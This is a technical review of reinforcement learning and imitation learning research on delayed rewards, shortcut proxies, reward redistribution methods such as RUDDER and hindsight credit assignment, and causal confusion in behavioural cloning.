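Neural networks usually learn smooth functions first, which helps them generalise, but temporal-difference (TD) learning works against this. Lyle and colleagues measured how much a training step on one state changed the predictions for others. Networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards came to behave almost like lookup tables, with learning about one state having little effect on others, while networks trained without reward did not. On ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, a value network trained only by TD was more table-like early in training than networks trained to choose actions.

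In the workshop example, the analysis suggests that one-step TD favours the light for a while. The final values rise gradually from the valve to the light, but the early estimates jump from near zero to a high value where the light comes on. Monte Carlo targets have the gradual slope from the first episode. Lyle and colleagues measured generalisation between states and to new levels, but they did not separate causes from proxies or test whether a network keeps its early light detector and continues to rely on it.

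As a remedy, the researchers trained a fresh network to copy the finished policy, so the copy never had to fit the early targets. On new ProcGen levels, the copies did at least as well as the originals relative to their training scores, and in several games they scored clearly higher. This is some evidence that the early targets do lasting damage. Copying would not remove a shortcut that the finished policy already followed, because the copy would learn the same behaviour.

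A designer can also shorten the horizon deliberately. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one-step TD with a discount γ below the intended γₑ makes exactly the same updates as TD with γₑ and an added penalty on squared value estimates, once the rewards and the step size are rescaled. The weight of the penalty is

(γₑ − γ) / 2γ

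Lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a penalty weight of 0.05. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which adds some bias but reduces sensitivity to noise. In random 4 × 4 gridworlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount gave more accurate value estimates when data were scarce, even though they measured accuracy using the original discount of 0.99. The benefit was greater when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the grid to another.

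The penalty applies to both causes and proxies. It reduces large estimates that arise by chance, but a lower discount factor also shrinks the real value of an early cause such as the valve.

In *Short-to-Long* (October 2026), Che, Ivanovic and Pavone reported higher scores from using features learned over short horizons. They trained four value networks side by side on the same experience, with discounts of 0.75, 0.917, 0.971 and 0.99. Each network learned only from its own errors and passed its hidden features to the network with the next-longest horizon. Only the network with the longest horizon chose actions, so the agent's goal was unchanged.

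Che and colleagues argue that networks with short horizons learn from steadier targets. TD targets contain the network's own estimates, which keep changing, and a change *k* steps ahead affects the current target in proportion to γᵏ, where γ is the discount. At 32 steps, the effect is 21.1 times smaller with a discount of 0.90 than with 0.99. Che and colleagues measured less drift with the shorter horizon in all 64 pairs of runs.

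The four-network agent beat its baseline on 40 of 57 Atari games. The median gain was 0.049 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. On simulated walking and running tasks, it finished ahead in 465 of 720 matched pairs, although it was behind on average during the first half of training. The short horizons contributed to the gain, since setting all four discounts to 0.99 lowered the average Atari score over training by 0.065, from 0.400. A single larger network with the same number of parameters scored 0.079 lower, so size does not explain the gain.

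These results concern scores and the drift of targets. In the ten-step workshop, the valve would be worth 0.08 times as much as the light to the first of the four networks, and 0.46, 0.77 and 0.91 times as much to the others. The first network would gain almost nothing by representing the valve, yet it supplies features to the other three. The last network can still learn about the valve on its own. To find out whether it does, an experimenter would have to break the correlation between a cause and a late proxy, then compare this agent with one trained only with a discount factor of 0.99.

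An agent can also reach a distant reward by making fewer decisions along the way. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026), agents that learn reusable features of where their actions lead did best with a moderate discount and each action repeated several times. If the agent repeats every action five times, a cause twenty steps back is four decisions away, and a discount of 0.95 per decision amounts to about 0.99 per step.

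### When the proxy accounts for the whole reward

In the original workshop, the light was never wrong. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a "shortcut screening theorem" for this case. The theorem assumes that once the shortcut is known, the cause gives no further information about the training reward, and that training needs far fewer examples to learn the shortcut than to learn the cause. Under these assumptions, it says that training on final outcomes allows a solution that earns nearly the full reward and represents only the shortcut, and that training will tend towards this solution.

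The first assumption directly implies that such a solution exists. The claim that training finds it has weaker support, because the proof compares how hard the two features are to learn and does not track how the network's weights change during training. The theorem's conclusion is that the representation carries no information about the cause beyond what the shortcut already provides, which is true of anything computed from the shortcut alone. The representation can still carry information about the cause. For example, if the light always accompanies a full tank, an observer can also learn about the tank from a representation of the light. Chen and colleagues note that their result weakens if the shortcut is hard to learn or the cause is simple.

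The study tested the idea on language models solving mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication, where the shortcut was to use the familiar rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 79 to 44 per cent correct after training on final answers, but only from 81 to 73 per cent after training that judged each step. The comparison does not isolate timing, because the memorised rules are not a signal that appears late, and judging each step adds information as well as giving it sooner.

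The first assumption fails when the light is sometimes wrong and the valve helps to predict when. The faulty light alone explains 64 per cent of the variation in reward. With a delay of five steps, adding the valve raises this to 77 per cent, so a network that uses only the light could reduce its error by learning about the valve. With a delay of twenty steps, adding the valve raises it only to 66 per cent. A longer noisy delay therefore comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumption, because less of the remaining error depends on the cause. Chen and colleagues allow for an approximate case, but they do not derive how much the network would learn about the cause when the shortcut explains a given share of the reward.

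LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed how a network trains when it can use an imperfect proxy for the correct label. The label in their problem depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input agrees with the label in most examples and is easy to use. They proved that a two-layer network first learns this easy input, exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so those examples produce only small updates, which hinders learning the true rule.

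The network relies on the easy input when exceptions, the examples where that input gives the wrong answer, are so rare that their share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule on its own, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on ordinary examples and 0 on the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, in a separate group of neurons, without forgetting the easy one.

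*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for how strong the proxy must be to gain this early lead. In its simplified model, a network at first learns the proxy faster than the core feature if the proxy's strength times its correlation with the label exceeds the core feature's strength. A light with a correlation of 0.80 would need to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the valve.

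The outcome may also depend on how examples are grouped during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models each training example as a player that pushes the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. A player's payoff is the drop in that example's error, and the choice with the higher payoff spreads in the next round, apart from occasional random switches. In this model, the population settles on the shortcut if every update uses the whole data set, but on the core feature if updates use small random batches. This is because core players have their highest payoff when grouped together, and random batches sometimes include enough of them for their payoff to exceed that of shortcut players.

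The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and that these parts barely interact. Li and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, where the label depended on the digit and the colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy on similar test images was 97.10 per cent when each update used the whole data set and 98.06 per cent when each used a batch of 128. A network that used colour alone would have scored about 90 per cent, so even the network with the lower accuracy must have correctly classified at least seven in ten of the images whose colour did not match the label.

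Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the images increased shortcut bias, while the randomness of small batches reduced it. Their model leaves out the noise that a delayed reward adds to the target. This noise is greater for early events than for late ones.

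## Reinforcement learning experiments that delay the reward

Even a short delay in reward can sharply lower the scores of trained agents. Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) tested this in *TD or Not TD*, using a first-person, three-dimensional maze. An agent lost 6 points of health every 8 steps and gained 20 from each health kit, up to a maximum of 100. Each kit also earned a reward of 1. The experimenters delayed both the health gain and the reward by 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps after the agent collected the kit.

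The experiments compared a Monte Carlo learner, which added up the actual rewards over the next 32 steps, with TD learners that used n-step returns of up to 20 or up to 5 steps. The score was the agent's average health at the end of an episode of 525 steps, or about a minute of game time.

| Delay | Monte Carlo and 20-step learners | 5-step learners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps (about 0.2 seconds) | Score 8–12% lower | Score 30–40% lower |
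| 8 steps (about 1 second) | Score 30–70% lower | Almost never survived the episode |
| 32 steps | Trivial score | Trivial score |

The pattern matches how far ahead each learner's returns extend. A 20-step learner combines returns of every length from 1 to 20 steps. When the reward is delayed by 2 steps, 18 of the 20 returns that start when the agent takes the kit include it, compared with 3 of 5 for a 5-step learner. When the delay is 8 steps, 12 of the 20-step learner's returns include the reward and none of the 5-step learner's do. At 32 steps, the reward is beyond the returns of every TD learner and at the limit of the Monte Carlo learner's.

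When a TD learner's returns are too short to reach the delayed reward, it depends on its estimates of later states to pass the credit back. The networks received only the current image, the agent's health and the time step, so nothing in the input showed that a reward was coming. The task therefore resembles the workshop with a hidden tank, and giving the networks memory might have removed much of the loss.

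Part of the loss also comes directly from the health arriving late. An agent that collects just enough kits to hold its health steady would finish about 6 points lower with a delay of 8 steps and 24 points lower with a delay of 32. Without a delay, the Monte Carlo and 20-step value learners scored about 77 and 78.

Amiranashvili and colleagues varied the spacing of rewards separately from their delay. They cut the number of kits in the maze from 16 to 4 and halved the rate of health loss to compensate. The Monte Carlo learner's score fell to 56.3 and the 20-step value learner's to 55.3, so rare rewards hurt these agents even when the rewards arrived immediately.

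In another experiment, they trained networks on a shooting task with either Monte Carlo or 20-step targets, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained the top layers from scratch. With the top layers retrained on 20-step targets, agents scored 31.8 using image features from Monte Carlo training and 18.0 using features from 20-step training. With the top layers retrained on Monte Carlo targets, the scores were 35.2 and 19.9. The training target therefore affected which features the network built, as the analysis of early TD targets would suggest. However, the experiment had no added delay, and the scores do not show what the two sets of features represented.

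### Delay in toy environments and Atari games

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) is a set of small environments in which an experimenter can change one difficulty at a time. The standard version has eight states and eight actions, and the reward for reaching a certain state arrives a chosen number of steps late. Only the reward signal is delayed, whereas in the maze the kit's effect on health was delayed too.

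All the algorithms did very well without a delay and worse as the delay grew. DQN, which learns action values with a neural network, was more robust to delay than A3C, which learns a policy and a value function together. Rainbow, an improved DQN, was somewhat more robust still. Rajan and colleagues attribute the losses to missing information. To act optimally with a delay of *d* steps, an agent needs the previous *d* observations and actions as well as the current ones, and these agents did not have the earlier ones. Tabular learners, which have no hidden features, showed similar trends.

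The same treatment affected Atari games unevenly. Added delay lowered scores most in Q\*bert, less in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, and often not at all in Breakout. Rajan and colleagues suggest that Breakout already has long delays between a useful action and its reward, so a few more steps make little difference. An experimenter who adds a delay to an existing game therefore needs to know the delays already in it.

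The platform can also add irrelevant features, which lowered performance in a task where the agent steers an object to a target. But these features change independently of everything that affects the reward, so they are distractions and cannot serve as proxies.

### The missing control

All these experiments measured scores, and lower scores could mean that the agents learned slowly about the cause, relied on something else, or both. In the maze, agents could have relied on a late signal, the health reading, which rose at the same moment the reward arrived. The experimenters did not test this by holding the reading constant or changing it independently. The reading would not have been a clean proxy anyway, because an agent whose health runs out can collect no more kits.

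To find out whether delay changes reliance, an experimenter would have to vary both the delay and the proxy, and then break the link between the proxy and the reward. In the workshop, the tank would take 2 steps to fill for some agents and 40 steps for others. In each group, half the agents would have a light that comes on one step before the reward, and the other half would have a light that comes on at random. Training would stop when all the agents collected the reward equally often, so that slower learning would not distort the comparison.

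The experimenter would then turn on the light above an empty tank and count how many agents left the valve shut. The experimenter could also put a light switch in the room to test whether any agents treated the light as a goal. The agents trained with a random light would be used to measure how much the light disturbs an agent that never had a reason to follow it. If delay makes agents rely more on the proxy, the difference between agents trained with the informative light and those trained with the random light should be larger after training with the 40-step delay.

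Researchers could run such an experiment on Rajan and colleagues' platform, because users can define their own transition and reward rules. They would only have to make an irrelevant feature copy the relevant state a few steps late during training, then stop the copying in the test.

Two published experiments use parts of this design. In *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of delay and noise in a game called Planned Catch. A fruit falls through a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide while the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, between 4 and 40. It starts in the middle column and needs at most two moves, so the agent can catch every fruit under any of these limits. A catch gives a reward of 1, a miss gives −1, and every earlier step gives a random reward unrelated to the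 agent's actions.

When the random rewards were plus or minus 1.5, a standard actor-critic agent (the same type as A3C) failed almost entirely if the paddle froze after 4 steps, and became competitive only when the paddle could move until the end. When the random rewards were plus or minus 0.5, the same type of agent performed best at nearly every limit on paddle movement. The harm therefore came from the noise that accumulated during the delay, which has a standard deviation of about 9 in the first case and 3 in the second. A long delay alone did little harm in this game, where the agent can always see the fruit and the paddle. The random rewards carried no information about the catch, so the game contained no proxy for the agent to follow.

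In the other experiment, from *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, with a single reward at the end of each episode. The task does not use 84 of the robot's 111 inputs. When the experimenters added random noise to these unused inputs after training, agents trained by three existing methods did worse, so their behaviour depended on those inputs. Agents trained by the team's own method were unaffected, because it had learned to withhold the unused inputs from the policy. Showing that delay caused this dependence would require a matching group trained with immediate rewards, and showing that agents relied on proxies would require inputs that predicted the reward during training.

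### Redistributing the return

The methods tested on Ant belong to a family designed to remove the delay by learning which steps of an episode contributed to the reward. The simplest, IRCR, divides the return equally among the steps. Another, RRD, learns a reward for each step by fitting the return from random subsets of steps, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) explains.

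The best-known method is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *RUDDER*. A recurrent network reads an episode step by step and predicts the final return at every step. The method then pays the agent the change in the prediction:

new reward at step *t* = prediction after step *t* − prediction after step *t* − 1

If the prediction jumps when the agent opens the valve, the agent receives most of its reward at that moment. The changes in the prediction add up to its final value, so moving the reward does not alter the total as long as the final prediction is correct. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the best policy stays the same whenever the new rewards in each episode add up to the original return. In tests on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than TD(λ). On Atari games, it improved a PPO agent most where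 rewards were delayed.

Crediting events that change the predicted reward has an advantage over crediting whatever happens close to the reward. In the original workshop, where the light never fails and nobody else touches the tank, a perfect predictor assigns the reward a probability of 1 as soon as the valve opens. The light comes on nine steps later and doesn't change that prediction, so it gets no credit.

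But the network has to learn to use the early event. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe an "explaining away" problem: a late state often contains everything needed to predict the return, so a network can rely on that state and ignore the action that led to it. They prefer training the network to predict the return at every step, which encourages it to use early events. If the network still retains no information about the valve, its prediction stays at 0.5 until the light comes on, and the light gets the credit.

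Even a perfect predictor assigns credit to the light when the delay is noisy. One example is the workshop where someone resets the tank at random and the light is correct nine times in ten. The table shows how much each of three events increases the predicted return, ignoring discounting. The last column is for the case where the agent leaves the valve shut and presses the test button, which turns on the light without adding water. The predictor's training data did not include the button.

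| Steps from valve to reward | Opening the valve, compared with leaving it shut | Light coming on after the valve was opened | Test button turning on the light, valve shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The credit in the third column is harmless because the light sometimes stays off after the valve opens, which lowers the prediction, and on average these losses cancel the gains. The valve therefore keeps a credit equal to its true effect. With a delay of 20 steps, however, pressing the button raises the prediction more than opening the valve does, although the button has no effect on the tank. With a delay of 5 steps, opening the valve still raises the prediction much more than pressing the button.

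The consequences depend on whether the method distributes the real return or the final prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow either. Suppose the agent pressed the button. If the method distributes the real return, it subtracts the false credit at the end of the episode. The best policy is then unchanged, but the subtraction is itself a delayed signal that the agent must trace back to the button. If the method distributes only the prediction, the error remains until the network has learned from enough episodes with the button. Until then, the agent can get more reward by turning on the light than by filling the tank.

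### Building causal structure into the redistribution

Zhang and colleagues' method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), tries to learn what produces the reward. It splits the state into components, such as the angle or speed of each joint, and learns on-off switches that determine which components affect the reward at each step and which affect the next state. The model adjusts the switches and the step rewards until the rewards add up to the observed return, with a penalty for every switch left on. The policy then receives only the components that affect the reward directly or through other components.

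Zhang and colleagues compared GRD with IRCR and two versions of RRD on eight simulated robots, giving one reward per episode of up to 1,000 steps. GRD scored highest on all eight. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it reached about 15,000, compared with 12,500 for the best alternative, and on Ant it reached about 6,500, compared with 6,000. GRD's scores also depended on the strength of its penalty on links. On Swimmer, after a million steps, agents scored 262 when the model kept 66 per cent of the links from state to reward, but about 159 when it kept 78 or 17 per cent.

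They also proved that the true links and step rewards can be recovered from data if there are no unobserved confounders, no effects within a single time step, and no independence between variables that arises by coincidence or exact cancellation (a condition known as faithfulness). The original workshop violates the second assumption because the light comes on in the same step as the tank fills. If the light and the full tank always occur together, a model that links only the light to the reward fits the return perfectly. Keeping both links increases the penalty, and nothing else in the training favours the tank over the light. The policy might still receive the water level if the model learned that the water controls the light.

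*SpikeCredit* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser kind of attribution for spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. A simple linear model scores each step from the robot's state, the change in that state and the effort of the action. It learns to make the scores add up to the episode's return. A second model learns to reproduce the pattern of these scores from the policy network's internal activity, and its output determines each step's share of the return.

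On Ant, the resulting credit had a correlation of 0.63 with the original step-by-step rewards, which the agent never received. The linear model relied mainly on forward velocity, which directly increases Ant's reward. The model learns only from how totals over an episode relate to the return, so it would rely just as readily on any by-product whose total rose and fell with the return. Yu and colleagues then trained the policy network to make the credit easier to decode from its activity. This raised the score on Ant from 1,404 to 1,670, but the same training could make the policy's own features encode a mistaken proxy.

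### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment starts from an outcome and estimates which action probably came before it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. Suppose an agent opens the valve in half of its episodes. If it opened the valve in more than half of the rewarded episodes, opening the valve gets credit. Turning left gets no credit if it is equally common in episodes with and without a reward. Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this turns credit assignment into supervised learning, because a network can learn to guess past actions from recorded episodes.

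In the version that Ramesh and colleagues use, the value of action *a* in state *s* is the average of

Σₖ γᵏ × [h(a | s, Rₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | s)] × Rₜ₊ₖ

Here π is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and h is the probability that it chose the action given the reward *k* steps later. In the noisy workshop with a 20-step delay, an agent that received the reward had opened the valve with probability 0.68, so the ratio h/π is 0.68/0.5, or 1.36. Since half of the episodes end in reward, opening the valve is worth 0.68 and leaving it shut 0.32, before discounting. The difference, 0.36, is the valve's true effect. Apart from the discount, the formula contains no penalty for longer delays.

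The original method also allowed the network to predict the action from a later state instead of the reward. If the valve stays in view, any later state shows exactly what the agent did, so the action gets credit for every later reward, including the irrelevant ones, and the advantage over ordinary policy-gradient learning disappears. An earlier method called COCOA avoided this by using later rewards, but it still gave each action full credit for the reward that immediately followed it. Ramesh and colleagues applied the hindsight ratio to that immediate reward as well.

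One test of the change used a task in which an agent decides at the start whether to take an umbrella, and its later actions have no effect. The right choice earns 0.02 at the end and the wrong one loses 0.02, while random rewards along the way add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The new method learned fastest, followed by COCOA, and both beat the actor-critic agents. The version that used later states was no better than the actor-critics. In Planned Catch with strong noise, the new method did well at every limit on the paddle's movement, including the 4-step limit at which the actor-critic failed.

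The method did much worse on Lunar Lander, where the ordinary actor-critic learned faster and reached higher scores. The game gives frequent rewards for speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that when a reward depends on several things at once, the network cannot identify which action produced it. The network also has to keep relearning, because the link between outcomes and past actions changes with the policy.

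The hindsight ratio measures a causal effect when the agent generated the data and the state includes everything that influenced its choice, as in Schulte and Poupart's argument. The same ratio could reflect a confounder if it is computed from records of other people's decisions. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) connects a related group of hindsight methods to the formal theory of treatment effects and gives conditions under which they are unbiased.

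Reward-based hindsight also handles the test button better than prediction does. It only divides up real rewards, so a lit lamp above an empty tank produces no credit. But it assigns credit to actions, not features. The policy network still receives the whole observation, so if a light always accompanies the situations in which an action leads to reward, the network can use the light to choose that action, even if every action is credited perfectly.

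### Skill and luck

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) devised a small test of whether credit goes to the actions that caused a reward. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, regardless of the agent's last action. They argue that the last action on the luck branch should get no credit, and that the first action should get more credit when it leads to a reward on the skill branch than when it leads to one on the luck branch.

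None of the established methods tested, including RUDDER and several hindsight methods, passed both parts. RUDDER assigns credit for luck. On the luck branch, the predicted return is 0.5 until the coin lands. A win raises it to 1, so the last action receives a credit of 0.5 for something it did not cause, and a loss gives it −0.5. These errors average out over many episodes, but they add noise to learning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, says that hindsight has the same problem, because knowing how an episode ended does not separate luck from contribution.

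The part of the test about the first action is more debatable. An agent that acts at random wins half the time on either branch, so its first choice doesn't affect its average reward. Li, Lee and Bareinboim want credit to reflect what the skill branch would be worth with a better last action. Their method passes both parts of the test by simulating the episode again with some actions replaced, keeping the recorded results wherever the simulated path matches the original.

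### Causal-chain bookmarking, step by step

Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, replaced the learned predictor with a statistical test. In the task, which comes from the RUDDER paper, the agent is a watch dealer who sees one of four brands, decides once whether to repair the watch, and finds out 50 steps later whether it made a profit. After the decision, two counters representing transport conditions rise at random and add to the delivery cost. On average, a repair gains 3.5 for two of the brands and loses 1.5 for the other two, but the profit also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11.

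The algorithm has four steps:

1. **Label the parts of the state.** For each part, the algorithm counts how often it changes after each action. It labels a part "clock" if it nearly always changes, "static" if it never does, "controlled" if the rate depends clearly on the action, and "noise" otherwise. It first assigns labels after 2,000 steps, or about 40 episodes. By then the "repaired" flag has changed after about 20 of the 1,000 "repair" actions and none of the others, since the action works only at the start. That is enough to pass the test.
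2. **Bookmark decisions.** The algorithm marks situations like those that came just before a controlled part changed. Here, that means the first step of the episode.
3. **Record returns.** For each bookmark and action, it keeps a running average of the whole episode's return. It ignores the parts labelled as noise, so it can pool episodes that differ only in transport conditions.
4. **Choose.** The agent tries each action at least 60 times at a bookmark. It then takes the one with the higher average if the difference is statistically clear, and otherwise continues to explore. At all other steps it acts at random.

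Selvakumar ran this bookmarking algorithm and RUDDER 20 times each until 95 per cent of recent first decisions were correct. Bookmarking took 1,532 episodes on average and RUDDER took 3,327. The labels were correct in every run. Bookmarking finished within 1,196 to 1,221 episodes in 19 of its 20 runs, largely because it follows a fixed schedule. It tries each of two actions 60 times for each of four brands, which takes at least 480 episodes. It then has to make enough correct decisions to raise the success rate, which is averaged over 750 episodes, to 95 per cent.

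This method measures causal effects because the agent chooses at random while it collects its averages, which makes each bookmark a small randomised experiment. It would give the test button no credit, since the average return would be the same whether or not the agent pressed it. The labels are a less reliable guide to causes because they are based only on changes that immediately follow an action. In the workshop, the algorithm would label both a light that comes on nine steps later and a tank that fills after nine steps as noise.

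Selvakumar also adapted the idea to a language-model agent that completes tasks by operating apps, where the state has no fixed parts to test. The adapted version bookmarks every tool call that changes something and gives most credit to the calls whose output is worded most like the final output, rather than to those closest to it in time. In one training run per method, the agent succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts (46 per cent) at the last step with bookmarking and 17 of 48 (35 per cent) without it.

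## Imitation learning: signals that appear just after a decision

The agents described so far learned from rewards. In imitation learning, a system instead learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats every recorded moment as a training example in which the input is what the expert could observe and the label is what the expert did. Each decision has its own label, with no delay. Timing still matters, because an action changes what the expert observes next, and that change can help predict the expert's next action.

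The best-known example is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the brake light is on, and the light stays off until the car brakes. This network relies on the light as a cue, but turning it on is not a goal, since nothing in its training rewards doing so.

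### How a short lag creates the correlation

In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, arrows run from each moment to the next. A pedestrian in the road makes the expert brake, which turns the light on in the next frame. The pedestrian is still there in that frame, so the expert keeps braking. No arrow runs from the light to the braking. The light and the braking occur together because both depend on the previous moment, which de Haan and colleagues therefore call a confounder. If an experimenter switched the light on by hand, the expert's braking would not change.

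Suppose the expert decides ten times a second and brakes once, for 3 seconds, in every 30 seconds of driving. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" fails on only two of those 300 decisions, when the expert starts braking and when the expert stops braking, so it is right 99.3 per cent of the time. A network that detects pedestrians but misreads one frame in fifty is right 98 per cent of the time. But a car that follows the light would never start braking on its own, and if something else made it brake, it would keep braking.

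The proxy is this accurate only because the lag is short. If the light came on half a second after the action, the rule would fail ten times in 300, making it less accurate (96.7 per cent) than the imperfect pedestrian detector. With a lag of 1.5 seconds, it would do no better than a rule that never brakes. A longer wait between the action and its by-product therefore weakens the proxy, whereas in the noisy workshop a longer wait between the valve and the reward favoured the light. The proxy's accuracy depends on how long the lag is relative to how long the expert keeps doing the same thing.

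### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the input included the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other, random noise replaced the number, and the game images had no symbol. The networks in both conditions had the same architecture, learned from the same demonstrations, and predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly.

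Policies that did not see the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better but played worse. The conditions differed only in this extra input, so this is strong evidence that it caused the worse performance. However, the lag was always one step, so the experiment does not show how the effect depends on timing.

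De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from overhead images. Networks that also received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations than networks without this history (a perplexity of 0.834, compared with 0.989). But when driving, they covered a distance of 145, compared with 269, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied a lot. Past positions reveal more than just the previous action, so this comparison is less precise than the one in Pong.

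They address this by testing which inputs cause the expert's actions. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it can act on any subset. Then they let it act with different subsets and compare the total rewards, or ask the expert what to do in states where different subsets lead to different actions. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes. The method works best when each input represents one thing. When they mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward after 30 episodes was −145 instead of −137.

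### The copycat problem

A policy can recover the previous action without a brake light, because two successive video frames show how the car is moving. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the "copycat problem", in which a policy predicts the expert's previous action instead of the next one. They expect this problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the observations. In the terms used for shortcuts in general, the previous action is then both predictive and available. When a traffic light turns green, a copying policy is wrong only when the expert changes from brake to throttle, but a car that follows this policy never sets off.

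*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) treats this as the same problem as "inertia", which Codevilla and colleagues described in driving policies that receive their own speed. In the recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary at the next moment, so the policy learns to keep it stationary.

Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies for six simulated robots copied their own previous actions. They hid the joint speeds, so a policy needed at least two successive observations to determine how the robot was moving. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the cloned policy's actions. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert on all six robots. With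 some cloned policies, HalfCheetah never started to move.

A robot that has fallen over and lies still is also predictable, so high predictability does not prove copying. The history also did not always do harm. On five of the six robots, policies with two observations scored higher than policies with one, though usually far below the expert.

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, ran the more direct test by changing one input at a time. A small network learned from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight to fly a simulated drone through forests. On held-out frames, the median error of its first velocity command was 0.02 metres per second, but the network failed all 60 test missions. Its input included the last command sent to the drone. When Lee replaced that command with one from another frame, the output changed by a median of 0.85 metres per second. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed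 it by only 0.01, which shows that the policy relied almost entirely on the last command.

Lee then withheld the last command, and the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. Masking a dashboard therefore solves the problem only if no other input reveals what the driver has just done.

Wen and colleagues tried to remove information about the previous action from the policy network's internal features. They trained a second network to predict the previous action from those features, and trained the policy network to make those predictions fail. The current action is usually similar to the previous one, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove what the policy needs. They therefore gave the second network the current action too, so that the policy network isn't trained to remove information the two actions share.

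On Hopper, this adversary alone raised the error in predicting the expert's held-out actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. The reward reached 1,086 when the method also limited how much information the features could carry. The expert scored 1,780. An earlier remedy, which randomly drops past observations during training, did poorly. Wen and colleagues explain that the proxy in their tasks is spread over many inputs rather than confined to one.

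They did not get a significant improvement on images. Chuang and colleagues addressed that case by having one part of their network read the history and predict the *change* in the expert's action. Copying the previous action does not help predict this change, which is close to zero until something in the scene requires one. A second part chooses the action from the current image and the first part's features. The method outperformed earlier ones in a driving simulator and on three simulated robots.

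### Confounding or feedback?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis, pointing out that the learner in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues could observe every relevant variable, so there was no true confounder. In the driving example, the pedestrian and the light indicate different actions in two frames out of 300, and in both the expert responds to the pedestrian. With unlimited and varied data and a flexible enough network, cloning would get those two frames right and ignore the light.

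They blame the combination of feedback with either limited data or a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. Once the car drives itself, each mistake changes the next input. A car that brakes by mistake then sees signs of braking and continues to brake, an effect they call latching. Its inputs grow less like the recorded ones, a change statisticians call covariate shift.

If a cloned policy makes mistakes on a fraction ε of the expert's inputs, it can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over a run of *T* steps. DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches, reduces this limit to *T*ε. For 300 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the limit is 90 mistakes for cloning and 0.3 for DAgger.

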